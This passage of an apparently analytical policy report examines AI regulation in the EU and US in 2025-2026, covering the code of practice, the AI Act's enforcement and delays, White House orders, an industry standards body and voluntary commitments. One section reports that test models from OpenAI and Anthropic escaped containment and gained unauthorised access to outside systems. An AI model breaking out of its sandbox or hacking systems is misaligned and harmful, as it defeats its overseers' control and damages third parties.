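Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies signed the code at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Anthropic as a signatory. No Chinese company had signed when TechInformed examined the first list.

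The number of signatures is a poor measure of commitment to safety. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Other developers may sign it, but the Commission then expects them to say which of their models will follow it.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It criticised the rest of the code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Its refusal to sign the rest is poor evidence that it resists safety standards, since it accepted the chapter that contains them.

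Meta refused to sign any part of the code. It argued that the code would hold back innovation and, according to Euronews, that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, also objected to both vagueness and burden, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and demanded more than the Act did.

Meta's choice helps to show whether vagueness or burden mattered more to it. It could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, so it was not objecting only to the rules on copyright. By refusing the code, Meta remained bound by the Act's general duties but gave up the more detailed account of how to meet them. A company whose main problem was vagueness would normally choose the detail. Meta's decision makes more sense if it believed that the code required more than the AI Office could demand under the Act alone, which is an objection to burden.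 Meta may instead have found the code's wording so unclear that it added to the uncertainty.

Signing is also weak evidence that the other developers liked the code, because the Commission gave companies reasons to prefer signing. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta refused to sign.

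### What a signature is worth

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the AI Office will focus on whether signatories follow the code. It will not necessarily treat a company as having broken the code if the company has not carried out every commitment immediately after signing. Signatories may withdraw at any time and can decide whether to sign later versions.

A company that refuses to sign the code must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission expects it to report its safety measures and explain why they are enough, for example through a "gap analysis" comparing them with the code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

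The gap analysis gives the code influence over companies that reject it. If the code called for an outside evaluation and Meta used an internal team instead, Meta might be acting legally, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that its team's evaluation was as good. Because the voluntary code has become the standard for comparison, developers have a reason to fight over its wording even if they never intend to sign it.

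A developer that signs the code still faces some legal risk. The third draft stated that following the code would not be "conclusive evidence of compliance". For the developer in the earlier example, who was unsure how much to spend on safety, the code narrows the range of possible requirements but does not set a single figure. The developer must weigh this added certainty against the cost of the code's more demanding measures, and companies with different practices can reasonably decide differently.

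### Why the technical standards came late

The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the detail missing from the Act's rules on high-risk systems. The request covers Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, on topics including risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management and the procedure for checking a system before sale. CEN and CENELEC gave the drafting to a joint committee called JTC 21.

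National standards bodies send experts to JTC 21, and the experts' employers usually pay for their time. This favours large companies over universities and consumer groups, although the consumer organisation ANEC helped draft the first standard. Campaigners such as Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, have counted the committee's members by employer. Such counts can show who had the opportunity to influence a text but not who wrote a particular clause, and they treat an expert who attends every meeting the same as one who never speaks. Consultants are also hard to classify, because their clients may be companies or governments.

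The committee worked slowly. CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard only three weeks before the main high-risk duties were due to begin, and companies could not rely on it until October.

Industry obstruction is one possible cause of the delay, but there are more ordinary ones. JTC 21 had to turn broad legal duties into engineering requirements for products as different as hiring software and medical devices, and committees that work by consensus take time to agree. The Swedish National Board of Trade's *Common Specifications* describes late standards across EU product law and says that they leave companies facing uncertainty and higher costs. Since standards for products without AI are also late, AI companies are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

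A company can gain from a late standard if legislators also postpone the legal duties the standard supports. Suppose complying costs a company €2 million a year with a standard and €3 million without one. If the duties begin on time, a one-year delay in the standard costs the company an extra €1 million. If legislators postpone the duties by a year as well, the delay saves it €2 million. Companies on the committee writing the standard therefore have a reason to slow down once they expect a postponement, even though they would otherwise have a reason to finish quickly.

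The Commission could also have dealt with the gap by issuing "common specifications", technical requirements that EU product law sometimes lets it adopt when the standards bodies have not delivered. These might have answered the complaint about vagueness without delaying the duties. But MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reports that Commission officials told EU lawmakers they were not considering mandatory specifications. To write them, the Commission would have had to find much of the expertise it had asked the committee to supply.

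### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Businesses viewed the August 2026 deadline with concern because they lacked standards and guidelines, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, with only six days to spare. The new dates are:

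- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software. This is 16 months later than planned.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. This is a year later than planned.

The European Union's legislators cited another delay besides the late standards. Member states had been slow to set up the national authorities that would supervise companies. That was a failure by governments, and there is no need to assume companies caused it. The legislators wrote that the delays together threatened to raise the cost of compliance so much that the original date was no longer justified.

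The treatment of general-purpose models supports this explanation. Their providers had a finished code to work from, and the Omnibus kept 2 August 2026 as the date when enforcement against them starts. If lobbying by the largest AI companies had driven the whole reform, we would expect them to have sought a delay to the duties that affect their models most directly. However, the high-risk rules apply to many more businesses, including European manufacturers, so postponing them may have had more political support.

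The Omnibus also made a change that late standards do not explain. Before the reform, companies had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI systems responsibly. Now they have to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. The new wording is more lenient but hardly more precise. In the text the Council of the EU published in June 2026, the legislators justified the change partly by the burden on smaller businesses.

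They also rewrote the definition of a "safety component", because companies could not tell from the old one whether their products were high-risk. The new definition covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and those whose failure would endanger people or property. The legislators explained that AI used only for convenience, efficiency or assisting users does not have a safety function. The change gave companies a clearer boundary and, in some cases, fewer duties, so a manufacturer that supported it might have been worried about vagueness, cost or both.

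The 16-month postponement could permanently exempt some products from the high-risk requirements. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new deadline, it can generally keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting those requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Companies with stable products could therefore benefit more from the delay than those that update their AI often.

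Some parts of the reform went against industry. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The legislators also chose fixed dates for the high-risk duties and told the Commission to have the supporting documents ready in time. Fixed dates give companies less reason to delay the remaining standards, although the first deadline was moved, so people may doubt that the second will hold.

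### Enforcement begins

Since 2 August, the AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in sales, that is $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. European law therefore gives the largest developers a much stronger financial reason to care what a vague duty means.

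The new powers also give companies more reason to cooperate. Anthropic signed the code in 2025. According to The Next Web, the EU still spent months asking for access to the company's Mythos model before Anthropic agreed in June 2026. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told the outlet that blocking an evaluation or refusing a request for information is now punishable in itself.

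Developers have gained some protection from arbitrary enforcement in return. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes rules, in force since 10 August, on how the Commission chooses independent experts, examines models and conducts cases that may end in a fine. A company can see the file and respond to preliminary findings. American developers have sought this kind of precision for government testing at home.

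The Next Web reported that the AI Office can restrict a model's access to the European market, but Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer on Ireland's AI Advisory Council, told MLex (2026) that it can do no more than impose fines. If Scannell is right, a developer could break the rules and treat the fine as a large business expense.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The first major dispute concerns events before the enforcement powers began. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

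Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already talking to both companies by 31 July. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said that the Office's requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

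On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A delay could have causes other than successful lobbying by the companies. The legal case is difficult, and President Trump had threatened tariffs after the EU fined Google under a different law in July.

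The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that a company has not yet put on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a developer plans a contained test and the model reaches the real world.

Both incidents fall outside the Act if the exemption is read broadly, because they happened during tests of unreleased models or in closed environments. Some lawyers told reporters in October that the Act does not cover such testing. On a narrower reading, the test became real-world testing as soon as the model attacked somebody else's computers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment.

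The Commission has suggested a third route, telling MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. People familiar with the planned investigations also told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this argument because it requires providers to deal with risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale. The third draft of the code likewise had signatories begin assessing risks during development. But a duty about development may apply only to models that a company eventually sells, and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope.

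The Commission's answer did not satisfy Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act. "That is not enough for legal certainty," he told MLex. He wants the Commission to explain its interpretation quickly, and says the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. Companies usually make this complaint about vagueness, but Lagodinsky supports strict regulation.

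The unclear boundary may favour developers because it makes a penalty less likely. Suppose a company faces a possible fine of $300 million, but lawyers see only a 40% chance that the courts will apply the Act to the incident. The expected fine is then at most $120 million, because the Commission must also prove the rest of its case. A developer could also keep risky work longer in the testing stage, where its duties are less certain.

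Vagueness could hurt developers too. A cautious company might cancel a useful test because it fears that an accident would bring it under the Act, or might hesitate to disclose an incident. Companies could also benefit from the ambiguity without having asked for it. Legislators had good reason to exempt research, because developers have to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous. A law that required a complete risk assessment before any testing would be impossible to follow.

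That argument does not justify leaving the test environment unregulated. A developer can check whether a model can reach the internet before testing what it would do there. The EU could therefore require secure containment and prompt reporting of escapes while leaving the choice of experiments to researchers. Such a rule would be clearer than the present exemption, but it would impose a new duty on developers that now treat testing as outside the Act.

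## US federal policy in 2026: from proposed review to voluntary commitments

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In 2026, officials and legislators in Washington considered reviewing new models before release, creating a regulator funded by the industry, and requiring a licence for advanced models. By early December they had produced a two-page accord signed by six companies and an executive order with a voluntary review.

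Much of the argument took place in private meetings and phone calls, so it is harder to trace who asked for what than in California, where Anthropic and others published their letters. Journalists and a lobbying firm are the main sources for two important texts, a draft order from May and a later draft that would have created a regulator.

### The June order

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May, and the White House had already invited leading AI executives (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump rejected the text hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a revised version in private on 2 June.

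The order is mainly about cybersecurity. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, sets out how its review works:

- Agencies have 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
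- The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together.

The window ends when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Some news reports wrongly describe it as 30 days before public release.

A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, points to a clause stating that the order does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much it sets up, including the classified benchmarks.

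The order specifies how long the review lasts and who decides, but the most important threshold is secret. In Diver's terms, the threshold may be transparent to the officials who apply it but inaccessible to developers. Developers can ask the government whether a model is covered, but they can't plan around the threshold without knowing what it is.

According to BGR, the May draft was much the same, except that it allowed up to 90 days of access and gave the Secretary of Commerce a smaller role. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the change to 30 days "a minor win for the tech industry". But he thought Sacks had lost the larger argument, because Trump had signed "practically the same document". The industry still feared that a voluntary review would later become mandatory.

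The shorter window meets the first two of the three tests of influence used for the state laws, because the text changed after companies objected and in the direction they wanted. It is less clear whether it meets the third, because Sacks's objections alone might have been enough to bring about the change.

In early July the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with developers. Citing the Financial Times, Stan (2026) reported in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* that these would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use new models in the United States and abroad. An announcement seemed possible within a week. A month later, officials were still preparing to show a draft to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The White House had not yet published how it would test models or what would follow from the results, according to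 SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

Meanwhile, the government was intervening in individual releases. According to SiliconANGLE, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model, fearing that foreign adversaries would use it to attack American companies and infrastructure. It also told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. These decisions were restrictive, and neither company could have predicted them from a published standard. Developers who have experienced this have a reason to want a formal review, even a fairly demanding one, if it makes such interventions rarer.

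### A regulator modelled on FINRA

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA regulates US brokerage firms, which fund it. It writes rules, inspects its members and can fine or expel those that break the rules. Nearly all brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law, so an expelled firm generally cannot continue that business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA, approves most changes to its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

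The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* summarises Hassabis's plan. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release to a body that would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then become a condition of deploying a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

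This went further than the June order, which deals only with hacking and rules out compulsory review, and further than Google's June white paper, which centred on audits of each company's own framework. The second stage would in effect have been a licence. How strict it was would have depended on the test results a model needed, and nobody could set those sensibly until the tests were more reliable.

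Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Officials later drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. No text was published, so it is unclear how precise the order's duties were or whether it would have let the regulator block a release.

### Zuckerberg's call and the stalled order

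Mark Zuckerberg telephoned Trump in the week of 17 August and raised concerns about a national AI regulator (Constantin 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, citing Politico). By early September, officials were weighing two models: a body like FINRA, funded by the companies it would oversee, and a voluntary ratings scheme like the Motion Picture Association's film ratings. Industry would run both, so officials were debating how much self-regulation to have.

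The order then stalled, and accounts differ on why. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, attributes the stall to public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which draws on the same reporting, attributes it to insufficient support for the draft inside the administration. Both could be true, since opposition from two prominent executives would have made it easier for officials who already disliked the draft to resist it.

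The FINRA-style option was still under consideration more than two weeks after Zuckerberg spoke to Trump, which suggests that the call alone did not end the plan. The call may have slowed the order or strengthened its opponents, but other people also had time to influence the decision.

The industry was also divided. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a body with federal oversight, while Meta and Nvidia opposed new regulation. The disagreement fits the companies' commercial positions fairly well. Meta releases open-weight models, which it cannot recall, and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone and could lose sales if development slowed. But the three developers that wanted federal oversight did not get it, even though they include some of the richest and best-connected companies in the country. Opponents of an order only need the president not to sign it, while its supporters have to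 settle the text, the agency in charge and the objections of every rival official.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

After the order stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved, according to 李. On 15 September, Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three were working on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had apparently not launched it by early December.

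The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 lists four planned tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certifying independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The federal testing body, CAISI, already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had enough resources.

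Several of these tasks address the complaint about vagueness. With a common definition of a reportable incident, for example, developers would know when to file a report, and outsiders could compare companies. But the founders have set out no enforcement powers. In the two-company race described earlier, each company is better off breaking an agreement that carries no penalty, however clearly it is worded.

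The authority could still gain some power over developers that never join it. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and someone has to decide which auditors are qualified. If Illinois officials, insurers or courts came to rely on the authority's certificates, those developers might have to use an auditor the authority had approved.

### Which models would count as frontier models

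The authority's reach depends on how it defines "frontier model", which its founders have not settled. According to 李, the founders do not expect to include Meta or many open-model developers in the first round of evaluations, but could include them later if their models become capable enough. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine whether a model is capable enough. Its membership rules are also undecided.

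Other definitions of which models are covered already conflict. Suppose a company with $100 million in annual revenue releases an open-weight model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and is unusually good at hacking. The model falls below California's computing threshold, and the company falls far below the state's revenue threshold. The model exceeds the computing threshold in Anthropic's proposed federal law, but the company would be exempt unless it spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. Under the June order, the NSA could decide that the model is covered, because only its hacking ability matters. Under the planned authority, coverage would depend on a benchmark that three larger, mostly closed competitors helped write.

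A narrow definition would leave out developers whose models may be just as dangerous and let them gain an advantage over the members by doing less on safety, while a broad one would impose the members' methods on companies that didn't help choose them. Some people in the industry worry that the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers, and so raise rivals' costs. Exempting Meta at first is only weak evidence that the founders don't intend this, because they could change the threshold later.

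The vagueness of the definition is also especially important because the definition determines whether the standard applies to a developer at all. A developer that does not know whether it is covered may reasonably do nothing, while one that is unsure only what "adequate" testing means can at least do some testing and ask for advice.

### Where the comparison with FINRA fails

Supporters of private standards can point to the advantages that O'Keefe and colleagues described, which are that practitioners draft the standards and can update them quickly. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that technological advances had helped to make the proposals of a House task force on AI obsolete, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Even the critics at the Council on Foreign Relations think a FINRA-inspired body that reports to the SEC could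 be a reasonable way to coordinate companies, though they have doubts about its design. The three critics include Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, who now leads AI work at the Brookings Institution.

The most obvious difference from FINRA emerged in September. Unlike FINRA, the planned authority has no government supervisor, and its members could leave without giving up much of their business. Industry would fund it, as it funds FINRA, but the authority would lack the public powers that help keep such funding from becoming a conflict of interest.

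The number of members matters too. FINRA oversees roughly 3,000 firms, so it can usually penalise one without endangering its budget. Suppose the new authority costs $90 million a year and its three founders split the cost equally. Staff writing a critical evaluation would know that if one founder left afterwards, the other two would each have to pay $45 million instead of $30 million, or the authority would have to cut its work by a third.

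The Council on Foreign Relations compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid the agencies rating their bonds, an arrangement that undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. To limit such conflicts of interest, FINRA has more public governors than industry representatives on its board, but this may not be enough because the public governors' own conflicts can shift over time. The Council would therefore separate three functions. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested", companies would pay for shared testing tools, and the evaluators would be separate from both.

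This would reduce the leverage in the example above. A founder that left could still withdraw money for testing tools, but it could not threaten the people who decide what counts as safe. Somebody else would have to provide the money, though, and a government that has declined to create a regulator may not want to pay for a substitute.

Access is another difficulty, because companies currently decide whether evaluators see a model, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. Even with secure funding, an evaluator with no right of access can examine only what the developer chooses to show. A member could satisfy a precise testing protocol on the version it submits while keeping a more capable one for internal use.

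AI evaluators have no measures as settled as those FINRA's inspectors use to check whether a broker kept its records and held enough capital. The Council's paper notes that models outgrow benchmarks, that published results often leave out their uncertainty, and that a certificate may be out of date once the system changes. These problems would affect public regulators too, since a government employee running the same unreliable test would get the same unreliable answer. They are therefore a stronger reason to be cautious about pass marks than to prefer a public body to a private one.

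Unlike FINRA's findings, findings about frontier models can also be national secrets. A body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. If it worked too closely with the intelligence agencies, it could become an extension of them without their usual protections, but if it kept too far away, dangerous capabilities might go unexamined. Foreign governments and the public may distrust the body if it measures only risks that concern American companies and security agencies and ignores effects on jobs, privacy and inequality.

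李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the earlier industry group, told The Information that founding such an organisation may not solve the problem. Companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to respond to public concern. The announcement is therefore poor evidence of the founders' intentions. Better evidence would be the authority criticising one of the founders and that company accepting the result.

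### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a different kind of agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensures that they do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
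- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord's clause on hacking comes closest to a requirement about results. It followed several incidents in which the signatories' models broke out of test environments. The other clauses mostly establish who checks whom, and do not set a common level of risk, a minimum set of tests or the qualifications an auditor needs.

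Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism to enforce it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

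The accord's terms help explain why Meta and Nvidia could sign it after opposing a regulator. Like the Illinois law, it calls for outside audits of controls that each company designs, but it has no fines and no official who can demand a better audit. Developers covered by the Illinois law will need an auditor by 2028 anyway, so the accord mainly commits them to getting one sooner.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions unanswered. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argued that it contained a "giant loophole" and asked who would audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but the objection is sound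 because the accord lets each company choose its own auditor.

In December the six signatories made their promises more precise by agreeing dates with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

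Outsiders can now check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, but not whether the audit is any good, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the internal standards that an audit would presumably use. That may help if an auditor points out gaps while a company is still writing its standards, but it could also draw the auditor into designing the controls it will later judge.

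### Did binding reviews become voluntary?

Constantin sees a pattern in these events, in which "binding review mechanisms come back voluntary after industry contact". The evidence supports only part of this:

| Proposal | Earlier form | Later form | Did a binding duty become voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government review of new models | May draft: up to 90 days of access | June order: up to 30 days, voluntary | Probably not, because the draft seems to have been voluntary too |
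| Hassabis's standards body | Voluntary at first, then a condition of US deployment | An industry authority without government oversight | Partly: no government stands ready to impose the second stage |
| White House draft for a regulator | An unsigned executive order | No order | Unclear, because its terms are uncertain |
| Joint Commitment | Promises without dates | The same promises with dates | No |

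The May draft is the strongest apparent example. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's 90-day testing as mandatory. BGR describes both the draft and the signed order as voluntary, and Lennett calls them nearly identical. BGR's account is more convincing because it compares the two texts and notes even a small change in the Commerce Department's role, so it would probably have mentioned a change from compulsory to optional review.

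The export controls on Fable do not fit the pattern either, because the government imposed a binding restriction even though its written policy was voluntary. Companies were better at keeping general duties out of official texts than at preventing the government from intervening in particular cases.

The administration also had its own reasons to prefer voluntary measures. In the opening of the June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), it refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" and praises the removal of earlier constraints on developers. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that when the companies signed the accord in September, the vice president spoke in favour of working with them instead of regulating them. The government's AI website,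 *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance", with China as the main rival. Officials with these views would probably have resisted a long mandatory review even without the executives' phone calls.

Fear of foreign rivals can also favour stricter rules. It is a reason to avoid delaying American models, but it was also the stated reason for restricting Fable. An official worried about China could support either a quick release or a strict security review, depending on whether falling behind or giving a rival a powerful tool seemed more dangerous.

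Administration officials were divided over regulation, as the draft order creating a regulator shows, and company pressure is most likely to matter when officials are divided. There is fairly good evidence that industry helped to shorten the June review, and the evidence suggests that Zuckerberg and Huang helped to stall the later order. It does not show that they turned a plan for binding regulation into a voluntary one, because the administration had never settled on a binding plan.

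### Preemption and the bills in Congress

The federal government also tried to limit what the states could require. In early June, members of both parties released a discussion draft that would have created a federal framework and temporarily displaced certain state AI laws. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the Justice Department had also joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Preempting state laws while keeping federal policy voluntary would have been the most lenient outcome for developers, because it would have removed state duties without replacing them.

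Congress has not passed such a law, and the direction of the main proposals has changed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that were under discussion on 4 December. None of them would override stronger state laws. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways:

| Bill | What developers would have to meet | Who would test the models |
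|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before each release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR's licence would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If so, the licence could make the government's power more predictable without making it much greater. A developer's response to the licence would also be a useful test of its complaint about vagueness, because a company that prefers case-by-case intervention to a published licensing procedure probably expects to do better in private negotiations than under a general rule.

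SAFE is the most restrictive of the three. Under the bill, CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. The oversight requirement could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. The bill leaves much of the detail to CAISI, so companies could object that it is both too vague and too restrictive.

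SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though just one Republican has sponsored it so far. Trump still opposes federal legislation of this kind. If SAFE passed, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

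## Conduct under commitments the companies wrote themselves

Developers had to bargain with officials, rivals and critics over safety standards in Brussels, Washington and the state capitals. They have far more control over their own commitments, where they can often choose both the wording and how much the commitments require. A company that objects to other people's standards mainly because they are vague should want to write precise ones for itself.

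### Promises to the White House

The first large set of commitments was only partly the companies' own. In 2023, the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments covering areas such as testing, security and watermarking. Fifteen AI companies accepted them, and Apple joined in 2024. The text was three pages long and the White House created no way to monitor the results, so each company could decide what counted as meeting the commitments.

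Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text, and accepted only evidence the companies had published themselves. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

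The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best, satisfying 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4%, while the other companies averaged 40.7%.

Some promises did much better than others:

| What the companies promised | Companies with enough public evidence |
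|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses their models are unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Test for all the risks the commitments list | 2 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

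The two promises that every company kept were easy to keep or good for business. A company could keep the first by joining a single government consortium, and the second was to disclose what a model can do, which customers want to know before they buy it. Companies averaged 92.2% on promises about tracing AI-generated content, but half of them got full marks because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%.

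The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because the companies agreed to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. A company may have excellent defences against theft and keep quiet about them to avoid helping thieves, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. But at least one company published adequate evidence for each security indicator, so the others could probably have revealed something without much danger.

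When a company has promised to publish something, a lack of public evidence is much closer to proof that it broke its promise than it is for other kinds of promises. Wang and colleagues found that even OpenAI had not adequately reported its main model's limitations or the uses it was suited to. The researchers may have missed a document, or expected more detail than OpenAI thought it had promised.

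The high scores should also be read with caution. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step because the text set no standard for how much protection was enough. The scores also do not show whether the commitments changed anything. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69% and those in the second averaged 44.6%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better.

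The scoring also gives a rough measure of how vague the text was. Diver suggested measuring a rule's transparency by whether its readers apply it in the same way. The two researchers had discussed detailed criteria with each other but initially agreed on only 75.6% of the scores, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. They disagreed partly because they read the wording differently. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough and have companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

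### Named dangers and open questions of degree

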